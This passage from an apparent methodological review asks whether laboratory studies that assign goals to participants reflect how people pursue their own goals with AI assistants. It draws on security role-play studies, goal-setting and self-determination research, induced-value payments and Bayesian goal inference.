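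Some of the results support role-playing. A study with only role-players would have concluded that the encryption signs and the pictures protect almost nobody, and the own-account group shows that this is right. But this agreement is weak evidence for role-playing, because if everyone with a real password at stake ignores a sign, role-players can't ignore it more often. Some people using their own accounts did heed the warning page, and a study with only role-players would have made it look less effective than it was for them.

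Schechter and colleagues still consider role-playing useful for comparing security features when every group acts out the same story. The comparison works as long as the role makes people about equally careless with each feature. It could fail if, for example, one feature relies on the user's fear of losing money and the other blocks the page.

Letting people use their own passwords does not remove the influence of the laboratory. *Emperor's* participants sat in a Harvard classroom and had signed a form promising that nobody would record sensitive information, which may have made them feel safe. *On the challenges in usable security lab studies* (2011) reports this problem in a repeat of an earlier study of browser warnings. *The Lab Study Troubles* (2011), a short account by LERSSE, the Canadian research group behind the work, describes a strong disparity between what participants did in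 the laboratory and what they said they would do in similar everyday situations. The participants attributed this to the security of the laboratory.

The participants may have been right about how they would act at home, but they were comparing what they did in the lab with what they imagined doing. People who click through warnings at home might not want to say so to a security researcher. Their answers are a reason to doubt the laboratory figures, but they don't show what the correct figures are.

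Researchers can find out more by testing people who don't know they are in a study, but this can harm them. Schechter and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers sent students fake emails without asking them first. When the email seemed to come from a friend, 72% responded, compared with 16% when it seemed to come from a stranger. Many of the students later said they felt angry and violated.

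### Four weeks of assigned conversation

Chatbot conversations often have no answer to find and nothing to steal, so researchers need other ways to see whether an assigned goal makes a difference. In a four-week trial, Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to a personal topic, an impersonal topic or none, and to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. Questionnaires measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

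The topics changed the conversations. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, reports that automatic classifiers found more emotional cues in the group assigned personal topics than in either of the other groups, both in what people said and in how the chatbot replied. This was to be expected, because the researchers had chosen the topics to steer people towards their feelings.

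It is much less clear that the topics affected anyone's well-being. The companion paper, which summarises the first version of the results, reports that among people who had used the chatbot for the same length of time, those assigned personal topics were lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than those who could talk about anything. In their revised paper, however, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

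The revised finding is more reliable. Even without the revision, comparing people with equal amounts of use was risky, because participants were assigned topics at random but chose how long to talk. If lonely people talk longer when they can choose the subject, someone who talked for five hours in the open-ended group was probably lonelier to begin with than someone who talked for five hours about assigned topics, and random assignment no longer ensures a fair comparison.

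The topics may have had an effect even though the result was not significant. Four weeks may be too short for anyone's loneliness to change much, and most participants aimed for roughly the required five minutes a day, or 140 minutes in all. They could also use their accounts for anything else, so someone who discussed history for the required five minutes might then have spent an hour on her own troubles. The groups' conversations may therefore have differed less than their assigned topics did.

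People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes on average, whatever their condition. The experimenters didn't assign the amount of use, so this result can't show that the chatbot caused the worse outcomes. People who socialised less at the start also tended to use it more. The most common condition among the heaviest-using tenth of participants was the engaging voice with no set topic. Freedom to choose the topic may encourage some people to keep talking, but this evidence comes from only about 98 people spread over nine conditions.

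People assigned personal topics showed more emotional cues than people who could talk about anything. The researchers had expected assigned topics to reduce emotional use, reasoning that most of it is voluntary. Assigned topics could have both effects. Most people probably don't tell a chatbot about their feelings unless asked, so a personal prompt raises the average. A few do so often, and a question about gratitude may keep them from talking about what they wanted to.

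The trial can't show whether a personal conversation affects people differently when they start it themselves. People in the open-ended group chose their own topics, but these did not have to be personal. The group therefore differed from the one assigned personal topics in both the subject and who chose it. A better test would compare people who choose to bring up a worry with people told to discuss the same sort of worry.

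In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, the controlled trial was more informative than natural use in one respect. On the ChatGPT platform, people who used voice had more emotional conversations than people who used text. But when the researchers decided who would use voice, they found no clear evidence that it made users more emotional. People who want an emotional conversation probably choose voice in the first place, so someone looking only at free use could easily have concluded that voice caused the difference.

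### Which differences recur

People seem to put more effort or care into a task when something of their own depends on it. They searched the web for longer and were more cautious with passwords, although differences in content could explain the longer searches, and the password result depends on pooling two small groups. In the chatbot trial, most participants did about the minimum, which suggests that a free choice of topic is not enough to make most people care about a daily exercise that someone else has set.

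The evidence that a task's content affects behavior is firmer than the evidence that ownership does. When experimenters assigned all the goals, image searches and local searches still took different amounts of time, and personal and impersonal topics still produced different conversations. A researcher who compares assigned tasks with people's own tasks should therefore expect a difference if the content also changes, even if ownership has no effect.

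Other findings rest on one study each. The lower number of queries and the heavier use of the back button come from people using a single search engine in 2005. The measured effect of role-playing comes from 57 customers of one bank. For search, however, Borlund found that people treated needs formed from a cover story much like their real ones, which suggests that a less precise assigned task might have reduced the difference.

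None of these experiments gave the same aim to two people, one of whom had chosen it.

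## Do people care as much about a goal they were given?

Workplace psychologists have repeatedly found that people often work just as hard towards a target somebody else set for them as towards one they chose. But effort is only one sign of caring, and two people can put in the same effort for different reasons.

### Telling people and persuading them

*Goal-setting theory* holds that people perform better with a specific, difficult target than with an easy one or an instruction to do their best. According to *Goal Setting and Task Performance*, a review of experiments from 1969 to 1980, targets work better when people get feedback on their progress, rewards such as money for success, and support from the experimenter or manager. When someone else assigns the target, people also have to accept it.

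In this research, a goal is usually a level of performance, such as making ten widgets in an hour. Participants who help set the goal have a say in how many widgets to make, but someone else has already chosen the task. The research therefore shows that people can adopt a stranger's standard and work hard to meet it, but not that someone told to look for a leather jacket cares about finding it as much as someone who needs one.

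Locke and colleagues also found that individual differences had no reliable effect in these experiments, and they thought this was probably because experimenters had assigned most of the goals. An ambitious person will presumably set herself a higher target than a timid one would, but that difference has much less chance to show if an experimenter gives them both the same target. The same can happen in a study of AI assistants. Some users would be happy with a rough draft and others would want every sentence right, but if experimenters assign everyone the same standard, they won't find out whether the assistant can tell these users apart.

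Psychologists disagreed about whether having a say in a goal matters. Gary Latham had generally found that assigned goals worked about as well as jointly set ones. Miriam Erez had found that people who had no part in setting a goal did worse and had less *goal commitment*, which is the determination to reach a goal and reluctance to drop it. Latham and Erez settled the matter by jointly designing four experiments, with Edwin Locke as mediator, and running them at the University of Washington and the University of Maryland. Latham, Erez and Locke published the results in 1988.

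The disagreement arose mainly from what the experimenters had said to people with assigned targets. Erez had told them the target very briefly, while Latham had also given them a reason to aim for it, an approach the three researchers call "tell and sell". People who got curt instructions were less inclined to accept the target, so having a say in the target looked more valuable in Erez's experiments than in Latham's.

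Latham and colleagues found four other differences that contributed. The targets were not equally difficult. Some participants set personal goals before the experimenter introduced any, so an assigned target could conflict with what they already intended. Some instructions built up people's confidence that they could succeed. Some instructions also told people to reject goals they disliked, which most employers and experimenters don't do.

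Assigned goals can have quite different effects depending on how researchers introduce them. Researchers who report the task but not how they introduced it leave out something that could have changed the result. If people care less about an assigned goal than about their own, it may be because nobody gave them a reason to care about it.

Unlike Latham's kind of explanation, which was addressed to the participant, a cover story doesn't necessarily give the participant a reason to pursue the goal. The Google task about having just moved explains why an imaginary person wants a grocery store's address, but not why the participant should make an effort to find it.

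### What the target leaves out

People who meet an assigned target may still suffer in other ways. W. P. Carey Magazine's *The problems with employee performance goals* describes 2019 research by David Welsh, Michael Baer and Hudson Sessions at Arizona State University. They followed officers in two urban police departments who had both goals from the organization and goals they set themselves. The 153 officers answered questions about their enthusiasm, anxiety and burnout, and 68 supervisors reported how much the officers did beyond their assigned duties, such as helping colleagues or staying late. In a laboratory, the researchers then had 132 students either set their own goal or work toward an assigned one. At the end, they asked the students to volunteer to stay and help with the research.

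In both settings, people whose goals came from the organization were more anxious, less enthusiastic, and less willing to do anything extra. The laboratory result is better evidence of cause and effect, since police officers who are already keen may be more likely to get a say in their goals. But the students who refused to help were refusing the researchers who had run the session, so they may have liked the researchers less without being any less willing to help other people.

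People using an AI assistant can do work that nobody asked for, such as reading the source behind an answer, telling the assistant a detail it didn't ask about, or pointing out a mistake that won't affect the score. If having their own goal mainly increases this extra work, an experimenter who measures only the assigned result could find no difference between assigned and own goals, and wrongly conclude that people cared about both equally.

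### Reasons for trying

*Self-determination theory*, a theory of motivation, sorts people's reasons for doing something by how far those reasons are their own. *Goal Motives, Approach/Avoidance Appraisals, Psychological Needs, and Well-Being* (Sezer, Riddell and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds. *Intrinsic* motives come from enjoying the activity, and *identified* motives come from believing that it matters. Psychologists call both of these autonomous. *Introjected* motives, which come from guilt or a need to feel worthy, and *external* motives, which come from rewards, punishments or pressure, are called controlled.

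*Self-concordance* is how well a goal fits a person's interests and values. Researchers usually ask people to rate each kind of motive and then calculate

self-concordance = (intrinsic + identified) − (introjected + external).

Suppose people rate each motive from 1 to 7. The woman who wants a leather jacket might give 5 for enjoying the search, 4 for thinking it worthwhile, 1 for guilt and 1 for outside pressure. Adding the first two ratings and subtracting the last two gives her a score of +7. A participant paid to find the same jacket might answer 3, 1, 2 and 6, for a score of −4. Both could spend ten minutes searching and find it.

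Self-concordance differs from goal ownership. Sezer and colleagues begin with the tennis player Andre Agassi, whose father pushed him into the sport as a small child. Agassi later felt empty when he became the best player in the world. But a student can also choose a degree himself and pursue it mainly because his parents would be disappointed otherwise, and someone who loves Minecraft may be delighted when an experimenter gives her a house to build. Researchers therefore can't tell whether participants care about a goal just from knowing who chose it.

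Sezer and colleagues combined results from 118 studies in 77 articles and dissertations. The more self-concordant a goal was, the more effort, commitment and confidence people reported (r = .29, or .42 after adjusting for differences between the studies). People also made more progress towards self-concordant goals, though the relationship was modest (r = .26). If both measures follow a bell curve, someone above the median for self-concordance has about a 58% chance of being above the median for progress, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

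The separate figures for each type of motive are more interesting.

| Correlation with | Autonomous motives | Controlled motives |
|---|---|---|
| Effort, commitment and similar responses | .38 | about 0 |
| Avoidance, such as ambivalence or giving up | −.15 | .21 |
| Progress towards the goal | .28 | −.02 |

People with strong controlled motives made no more or less progress than others, but they were more likely to have mixed feelings about the goal or to give it up. In a study of AI assistants, this could matter most when the assistant fails. A participant who is there for the fee may report the failure and stop, while someone with the same problem at home would try to find a way around it.

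These correlations don't show that a more self-concordant goal makes people work harder, since people may also come to value a goal because it is going well. The results also varied widely between studies. Sezer and colleagues estimate that in a new study, the true correlation between self-concordance and effort or similar responses could be anywhere from slightly negative (−.08) to very strong (.77). They also note that effort and progress are so closely related partly because researchers measure them in similar ways.

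A more basic problem with applying these results to the laboratory is that people had chosen their own goals in most of the studies. Somebody else had assigned the goal in only 3 of the 34 studies that used a single score for self-concordance, and in 10 of the 84 in the analysis that separated the two types of motive. Sezer and colleagues had expected stronger relationships for goals that people set themselves. The overall results changed little when they adjusted for assignment along with eight other features of the studies, but they did not report how assignment alone affected each correlation, which would have been hard to determine with so few assigned goals.

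The goals also lasted much longer than a laboratory task. In studies that followed people over time, the first and last measurements were about 153 days apart on average. Pressure and rewards plausibly don't keep people going for five months, but they may work well for a twenty-minute task.

Experimenters may be able to influence motives as well as measure them. Athletes tend to have more autonomous motives when their coaches offer choices and acknowledge that some things are unpleasant. Sezer and colleagues found a correlation of .29 between autonomous motives and all the helpful circumstances and personal traits they grouped together. The coaching finding fits the Latham–Erez result, since explaining a goal also treats people as having reasons of their own. But it may not carry over to experiments, because coaches and athletes know each other for years and an experimenter has only a page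 of instructions.

According to the original theory, reaching a goal does people more good if the goal is self-concordant. If so, helping someone reach an assigned goal would benefit her less than helping her reach one she believed in, even if the scores were identical. Five studies tested the theory's claim directly. Some found the expected effect, one found no significant effect, and an unpublished one found the reverse for people's psychological needs. The claim is plausible, but researchers can't yet rely on it.

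### Paying people to want something

Economists address the problem of motivation differently. They can pay participants according to how well they achieve an assigned goal, so participants don't need to care about the goal for its own sake. A preference created in this way is called an *induced value*. Vernon Smith developed the idea in seminars at Purdue University in the 1960s and set it out in a short paper, *Experimental economics* (Smith, 1976). A later chapter, *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory* (Smith, 1980), explains how it works and where it can go wrong.

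Suppose an experimenter wants to study a market but doesn't want the results to depend on who likes apples. She invents a commodity with no use and promises a buyer $5 for the first unit he brings her, $4 for the second and $3 for the third. If the market price is $3.50, he gains $1.50 on the first unit and 50 cents on the second but would lose 50 cents on the third, so he should buy two.

In general, let *R*(*q*) be the amount the experimenter pays the buyer for *q* units and *p* the market price of each. The buyer keeps *R*(*q*) − *pq*, which he values at *U*[*R*(*q*) − *pq*]. He does best at the quantity where *R*′(*q*) = *p*, meaning one more unit would bring in just what it costs. This condition doesn't depend on *U*, so the experimenter doesn't need to know how much he enjoys money or what he plans to do with it, as long as he prefers more to less. By choosing *R*, she decides what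 he will want in the experiment and knows it exactly.

Smith denies that this is peculiarly artificial. A share certificate is also worthless apart from what its holder can claim with it. Nobody would have bought stock in Chrysler without a right to some of the company's earnings and assets.

For the method to work, people must want more of the reward, however much they already have. The reward must depend on what they do, in a way they understand, so a flat fee for turning up doesn't count. It must also be large enough to outweigh their other motives, including boredom, tiredness and any pleasure they take in the task. Smith adds that people may care about what others are earning. Experimenters usually prevent this by telling each participant only about their own payments.

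Effort is the hardest of these to deal with. A buyer has to watch the market, think and make offers, and the experimenter can't see how much of a burden this is to him. She knows the gross value of a unit because she set it, but not its value to him after subtracting that burden. Smith's practical solution was to pay a small commission on each trade, five cents in the two market experiments he describes, and to make rewards large compared with the complexity of the task.

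Studies of AI assistants often don't meet these conditions. Everyone who built a Minecraft house for the AssistanceZero study received a $20 gift card, and everyone who tried the agents in Shome and colleagues' study received $25. Such payments give people a reason to take part but not to do the task well. The programmers in Becker and colleagues' experiment earned $150 an hour, so the pay itself gave them no reason to hurry, though they had their own reasons to want the work finished.

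*ChatBench* did pay for results, at ten cents for each correct answer on top of five dollars for finishing. Suppose that a participant could spend another minute checking the chatbot's answer, and that this would raise her chance of being right by ten percentage points. The minute earns her 10% of ten cents, which is one cent, or 60 cents an hour. More generally, if the bonus is *b*, the check raises the chance of success by Δ and the time and trouble cost her *c*, then checking pays only if

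*b* × Δ > *c*.

If she values her time at $12 an hour, a minute costs her 20 cents, and the bonus would have to be more than $2 per question to justify the check. With a ten-cent bonus, no one-minute check is worth her while, because even turning a certain mistake into a certain success would earn her only ten cents. She gets the five dollars whenever she finishes, so every minute of checking lowers her hourly pay.

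For someone asking a chatbot about her own tax return, where a mistake would cost her $300, the same ten percentage points are worth $30, which is 3,000 times what they are worth to the participant. She may well check answers that the participant let through.

People don't calculate like this for every question. Many participants will check anyway because they are curious or dislike being wrong. Smith calls this satisfaction "game value" and considers it harmless if it rises with the payment, since it then pushes people in the same direction as the payment. But if most of the motivation comes from curiosity and pride, the experimenter isn't controlling it. Some participants will be more motivated than others, and a question about history may motivate them more than one about accounting.

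Smith (2002) points out in *Method in Experiment* that experimenters who test a theory also assume, usually without saying so, that the payments are adequate. If the prediction fails, the theory may be wrong or the payments may have been too small. For example, if people using a chatbot keep accepting its wrong answers, they may be unable to recognize the mistakes, or they may not have bothered to look. A researcher could find out by randomly assigning people to earn ten cents, one dollar or ten dollars per correct answer. If accuracy rises with the bonus, low stakes were part of the problem. If accuracy stays flat while people take longer over their answers, they probably can't spot the mistakes even when they look.

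Paying people more would increase their effort, but it wouldn't make the goal their own, because money is an external motive. Economists rely on payment, while Sezer and colleagues found that controlled motives, such as pressure and rewards, have almost no relationship with progress. Duration most likely explains this apparent conflict. A bonus that arrives within the hour may work well on a short task, even if controlled motives do little for a goal that takes months.

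Payment also works only where the experimenter can write down a rule for it, such as paying for each correct answer or for each block that matches a blueprint. Paying participants to plan a holiday they would enjoy is much harder, because only they can judge the plan, and they could collect the money by praising whatever the assistant produced.

### Pleasing the experimenter

Participants may also want to help the people running the study. They can pick up on *demand characteristics*, which are cues to what the experimenter expects or hopes to see, such as the study's title, the order of the tasks or the interviewer's tone of voice. A participant who suspects that her interviewer built the assistant may rate it generously out of politeness.

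Cues about what the interviewer hopes to hear probably matter more when the goal is assigned. A woman planning her own holiday will be annoyed by a bad hotel regardless of those cues. If the holiday is invented for the study, the interviewer's approval may be the main thing she has to gain.

The cues can also make people look more careful than they normally are. Shome and colleagues' interviewers listened over Zoom while participants worked and periodically asked how they thought the agent was doing. Someone who has to answer that question will probably read an itinerary more closely than she would alone. The Google participants had nobody watching them and finished their assigned searches quickly.

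Participants in the agent study also rated the agents generously. Fourteen of the 31 encountered at least one operational error, yet the average usability scores for each combination of task and agent ranged from about 70 to 91 out of 100. Shome and colleagues suggest that novelty may explain part of this, since none of the participants had used such agents before. Politeness may also have raised the scores, although participants had less reason to be polite because the researchers had not made either agent.

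The simplest precaution is to hide which system the researchers favour, as the Minecraft and programming studies did. Researchers can also show the instructions to people who won't take part and ask them to guess the results. If these people guess correctly, participants could have worked out what to do from the instructions alone.

Researchers can also give the cue deliberately and measure its effect. Suppose they tell half their participants that they expect a new assistant to get higher ratings than an old one, and tell the other half the opposite. The new assistant leads by 1.2 points in the first group and 0.8 points in the second. Without any hint, its lead should lie between these figures, so politeness can't account for all of it. This assumes that an open hint is at least as strong as any that participants would pick up for themselves, and that they don't react by doing the opposite.

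### Making a given goal feel personal

Experimenters can also try to assign goals that people will care about anyway. Borlund tries to do this for search engines with cover stories, which she calls simulated work task situations. Her story about looking for a job after graduation will presumably mean more to a student in her last year than to someone who retired long ago, so researchers need to choose stories that suit the people in the study. Borlund found that a good story produces realistic searching, but someone can search realistically for a job she doesn't need and still not mind much if she fails to find one.

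Shome and colleagues chose tasks with emotional stakes because they worried that participants who didn't care about the result could "trivially declare victory" and accept work they would reject in real life.

Two of the three task scripts begin with the word "Imagine". One describes a holiday in a city the participant has never visited, and the other a $2,000 stipend that expires after 90 days. Participants could spend the stipend only on education, health or their career, and had to explain how each purchase fitted their goals in life. In the third task, participants made slides for a talk that nobody had to give. Their fee did not depend on the quality of their work.

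The participants did bring preferences of their own. One complained that the agent had not asked whether he wanted one bed or two, or a view of the pool or the plaza. Many wanted to pick their own flights because they were weighing frequent-flyer miles, stops and departure times in ways that were hard to put into words. One participant asked for slides about bats, got almost nothing but photographs, and objected that he didn't know enough about bats to give a talk from the slides. The experimenters had supplied none of these standards, and an answer key would not have included them.

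But people can have a preference without caring whether it is met. A man can truthfully say he prefers a view of the pool and not mind which room an imaginary hotel gives him. Shome and colleagues report no measure of how invested participants felt, so their study shows that the tasks brought out personal preferences, but not how strongly people held them. The researchers did have a label for interview comments in which users seemed less attached to something because an AI had made it. Low investment may therefore come from the assistant's part in the work as well as from the experimenter's choice of task.

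Smith warned in 1980 that asking people to act as if profits were real can be informative, but that the results are more likely to vary with the experimenter, the participants and the complexity of the task. One remedy is to make some of the imaginary consequences real. With 20 participants, a researcher could draw one name at random and spend $2,000 on the things on that person's list. Each participant would then have an average of $100 at stake, in things they had chosen. The researcher could also ask people how committed they felt, let them carry on unpaid after the session, and check a week later whether anyone had kept the list.

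## Is a person easier to read when the goal was assigned?

How well an assistant can guess what someone wants depends on how much that person's behaviour reveals. People with assigned goals probably reveal more overall, but most of the likely reasons are things experimenters supply along with the goal, such as a list of possible targets or the words to describe one.

*Legibility* is how easily an observer can infer a person's goal from what the person does or says. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa scored it for the reverse case, in which a person watches a robot reach for one of two objects and has to tell which. The score is the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal over the whole movement, with early moments weighted more heavily because a correct guess is more useful the sooner it comes. The same score works when a person acts and an assistant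 watches.

Legible behaviour can differ from predictable behaviour. Someone who already knows which of two objects a robot is reaching for will expect it to go straight there. Someone who doesn't know can tell sooner if the robot swings wide, away from the other object. Dragan and Srinivasa showed 297 people slow videos of a dot moving towards one of two targets, and asked them to stop the video once they felt sure which. People did better with exaggerated paths than with the straight one. But in a follow-up with 90 people, viewers of the most exaggerated path were less confident than viewers of a moderately exaggerated one. Very odd movements also made people more likely to think the dot was heading for neither target, a possibility that the formula used to generate the paths had left out.

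### From actions to a goal

The usual way to calculate these probabilities is Bayes' rule. An observer starts with a probability for each possible goal, P(θ). After seeing actions *a*₁ to *a*ₙ in states *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the observer revises it:

P(θ | actions) ∝ P(θ) × P(*a*₁ | *s*₁, θ) × … × P(*a*ₙ | *s*ₙ, θ).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the last step is to divide by the total over all goals to make the probabilities add up to one.

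To use the rule, the observer has to know how likely a person with each goal would be to take each action. Most researchers assume that people are *noisily rational*, which means that they usually choose good actions but sometimes don't:

P(*a* | *s*, θ) ∝ exp(β*Q*(*s*, *a*; θ)).

*Q*(*s*, *a*; θ) measures how well things will turn out for a person with goal θ if she takes action *a* in state *s* and acts sensibly afterwards. β measures how reliably she picks the better action. If β is zero, she chooses at random, and if it is very large, she almost never makes a mistake.

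Suppose a woman wants a jacket either for the office (A) or for riding a motorcycle (B), and an observer thinks these equally likely. On each page she can click an office link or a motorcycle link. Someone with goal A clicks the office link 80% of the time, and someone with goal B clicks it 20% of the time. She clicks the office link twice. The probability of A is now

(0.5 × 0.8²) / (0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2²) = 0.32 / 0.34 ≈ 94%.

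But she may not have decided what the jacket is for. Let the observer give a third of the starting probability to A, a third to B and a third to "undecided", and suppose that an undecided person clicks either link half the time. After the same two clicks, the probability of A is

0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2² + 0.5²) = 0.64 / 0.93 ≈ 69%.

Most of the remainder, 27%, is on "undecided". She would have to click the office link six times in a row, instead of twice, to bring the observer back to 94%.

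An observer who ignores the third possibility, that the person is undecided, will be more confident without having any more information. An undecided person will click the same kind of link twice in a row half the time, and the observer will then be 94% sure of a goal the person doesn't have. Leaving out "undecided" is safe in a laboratory because the experimenter has given everybody a goal. An assistant that leaves it out can therefore look well calibrated there and be badly overconfident with people who are still making up their minds.

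### What comes with an assigned goal

Experimenters usually draw assigned goals from a short list, and the assistant often has that list. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that infers goals from a person's movements and ambiguous requests, such as one for "the red key" when there are several. The possible goals were four coloured gems in one test and 6 to 12 household tasks in another. The program started by treating every goal as equally likely, and there were few enough goals for it to check each one. This approach works well when researchers have written the list, but nobody can list everything that a visitor to a shopping site might want.

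The same behaviour reveals less about a person's goal when the list of possible goals is longer. If the woman could have any of ten equally likely goals, and the nine besides A each make the office link as unlikely as goal B does, her two clicks raise the probability of A to 64% instead of 94%.

Participants can also reuse the wording of an assigned goal, as in the Google task about finding a grocery store. People searching for themselves often leave out words that would show an observer what they want. In *Reliability and Validity of Query Intent Assessments*, Verberne, van der Heijden and colleagues had 11 researchers and PhD students label 605 of their own Google queries. The searcher had wanted pictures in 33 cases, but none of these queries contained a word like "image" or "picture". The searchers marked 90 queries as depending heavily on time or date, and only two of those contained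 a time-related word. A participant whose instructions say "find a picture of photosynthesis" would be much more likely to type "picture".

An assigned goal also stays the same. Bayes' rule, as used above, treats every action as evidence about a single goal. If the woman clicks the motorcycle link twice, changes her mind and then clicks the office link twice, the evidence cancels out and the observer is back at 50%. She has to click the office link twice more before the observer is 94% sure of her new goal.

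Practice should also make people easier to read, because someone who has already built the same house, like the participants in the AssistanceZero test, will hesitate less and make fewer mistakes. In the formula, this means a larger β. How much the observer learns from each click depends heavily on β. If β were half as large in the jacket example, an office click would be only twice as likely under A as under B, instead of four times, and two clicks would take the observer to 80%. But β could also fall when the goal is assigned. A bored participant who doesn't care which jacket she finds may click carelessly, so the observer would learn less from her clicks than from those of someone who wants the jacket.

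### Showing and doing

People can also make their goals obvious on purpose. Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Showing versus Doing*, tested how behaviour changes when people want an observer to learn from it. They start from the example of teaching someone the idea of even numbers. The numbers 2, 18 and 202 make a better lesson than 2, 2 and 2, although both sets are perfectly even, because a learner could take the second set to mean "the number two". Their model applies this to actions. A person who is showing chooses a path with probability

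P(path | goal) ∝ P(observer infers goal | path)^α,

where α is how strongly she favours the most informative paths. The probability inside the formula comes from Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the observer thinks she is simply doing the task.

In the first experiment, people moved around a small grid with three places where a reward could be. The experimenters told every participant where the reward was on each round. Some participants earned a bonus for reaching it. The others earned a bonus based on the performance of a partner who would see their moves but didn't know the location. For two of the locations, one route to the reward revealed its location more clearly than the others. Each location came up three times, and participants with a partner took the more revealing route 1.82 times on average, compared with 1.05 times for those without one. They took it more often even though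 reaching the reward would have revealed its location anyway.

The second experiment used coloured tiles, some of which took points away. Participants who were showing took detours over the safe colours, revisiting squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the others. The detours did not significantly change how many points they won. Ho and colleagues then fed both sets of paths to a standard program for inferring goals from behaviour. The program was built on the assumption that everyone was just doing the task, yet it inferred the values of the tiles more accurately from the people who were showing.

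Participants had assigned goals in both conditions, so the experiments can't show how owning a goal affects legibility. They do show that people with the same goal can differ a lot in legibility depending on whether they think somebody is trying to infer it. Participants in a study of an assistant often know that it is guessing their goal, and they may want the demonstration to go well, so some probably exaggerate a little. Someone using an assistant at home also benefits from signalling her goal, but she may be thinking about something else.

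Whether this matters depends on what the assistant expects. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building example, a block at the side suits both shapes and a block on top suits only the second. A robot that assumes the person is merely building can't be certain which shape they want when it sees a block at the side. But if people who want the second shape always chose the top, which suits them just as well, a block at the side would show that the person wants the first. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's model, the person chooses the block that a less sophisticated robot would respond to best, and the actual robot interprets the block on that assumption. The two can reach this convention without agreeing on it beforehand.

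It works perfectly if both follow it. Suppose that people want the first shape in a quarter of games and that the robot's starting belief matches this. Applying the rules of the example gives these shares of games that end in the wrong shape:

| | Person simply builds | Person signals |
|---|---|---|
| Robot does not expect signals | 25% | 25% |
| Robot expects signals | 37.5% | 0% |

The 37.5% arises because three quarters of people want the second shape, and half of those people put the block at the side if they aren't signalling. The robot takes this as proof that they want the first shape. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that a robot that expects signals from a person who isn't sending any always does worse than a robot that expects none from a person who is.

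If laboratory participants signal and ordinary users don't, a robot that expects signals could make no mistakes in the study and then do worse than a simpler robot once people take it home. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac are more optimistic, arguing that a robot that treats people's actions as meaningful is easier to steer, whether or not its model of people is accurate. This is plausible for someone who has used the robot long enough to learn how it interprets a block at the side. Their results come from theory and simulation, so they don't show how quickly real people would learn this.

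An assistant can also act in ways that make a person reveal more about their goal. In a cooking game described in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), the robot helps with steps that suit several possible meals while steering the person towards an action that only one meal needs, which a passive observer would have to wait for. If the experimenter has assigned the meal, that action reveals the assignment. But someone who hasn't chosen a meal may just reach for whatever is nearest at that point, and in that case the robot will have caused the preference it infers.

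### Reading goals people brought themselves

Observers have had trouble identifying goals that people chose for themselves. For *Task Behaviors During Web Search* (Russell, Tang and colleagues, 2009), researchers labelled 700 web sessions and sorted the tasks they saw into seven basic kinds. They then had 23 searchers label 252 days of their own sessions. The searchers' labels were the most accurate. Outside observers and automatic classifiers had great difficulty inferring what the user was trying to do, or even where one task ended and the next began.

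The searchers had an advantage because they knew best what they had wanted. But the trouble with task boundaries suggests that assigning goals also helps by making clear where each task begins and ends. In the Google experiment, participants marked the end of each task, so nobody had to work out which searches belonged together.

Verberne and colleagues measured how closely outsiders' labels for search queries matched the searchers' own. Four of the researchers served as the outsiders, and at least two of them labelled each query. The study scored agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

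| What the judges had to decide | Agreement between outsiders | Agreement with the searcher |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Whether location matters | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Whether time matters | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Looking for information, a particular site or a transaction | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Something specific or just exploring | 0.26 | 0.05 |

Outsiders could usually tell roughly what a query was about, but they did little better than chance at telling whether the searcher had a specific result in mind. An assistant needs to know this before it leaves out "undecided". The outsiders also agreed with each other more than with the searcher on six of the seven questions in the study, so two outsiders who agree may be making the same wrong guess. These outsiders were the searchers' colleagues, which gave them some advantages over strangers.

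Outsiders in both studies labeled only searches that people made for their own goals, so the results can't show that those goals are harder to read than assigned ones. Some of the difficulty surely comes from how little a few typed words reveal about anyone.

Newer systems have much more data to work with. *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh et al., 2026) describes Tempo, a program that takes screenshots of everything a person does on a computer and uses a language model to infer their long-term goals. It groups clicks and keystrokes into actions, actions into recurring activities, and activities into what psychologists call *strivings*, such as trying to build a stable home for a growing family. Fourteen people ran it on their own laptops for a week and then rated the goals it had inferred.

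Participants rated the accuracy of the inferred goals, meaning how well they were grounded in what the participants had done, at an average of 1.25 on a scale from −3 to +3. This is impressive given that the program had only a week of observations. But the same actions can serve different goals. Someone who compares rents in a new city and texts her partner about schools may want stability for her children, or may want to leave a community where she no longer belongs. She could do the same things for either reason. Under Bayes' rule, actions that are equally likely under two goals don't change the relative probability of those goals, so another week of the same actions wouldn't help distinguish them.

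Some participants couldn't say what their goal was either. One said of a wrong inference, "I don't really know what the goal is myself", and wanted the program to offer alternatives. Several others accepted an inferred goal because they found it flattering, without looking at the evidence. Sapkota and colleagues hadn't assigned goals, so they could check the guesses only against participants' opinions, which the program's suggestions could influence.

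Being watched also changed what people did. One participant worked harder than usual, another suppressed distractions and a third blocked WhatsApp. They were showing, in Ho and colleagues' sense, but they showed the person they would have liked the program to see. People's own goals may therefore be easier to read under observation, but also less like the goals they normally pursue. A few participants, however, said they thought about the program less as the week went on.

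### Answers a role-player doesn't have

An assistant can ask a person about her goal as well as infer it from her behaviour, and someone with a real need can answer more of its questions. The woman with the motorcycle knows how far she rides, whether she gets cold and what she disliked about her last jacket. A participant who was given only a colour, a size and a price limit has to say that she doesn't know or make something up. If she makes something up, the assistant will treat her answer as evidence about her goal, even though the assigned goal doesn't include it.

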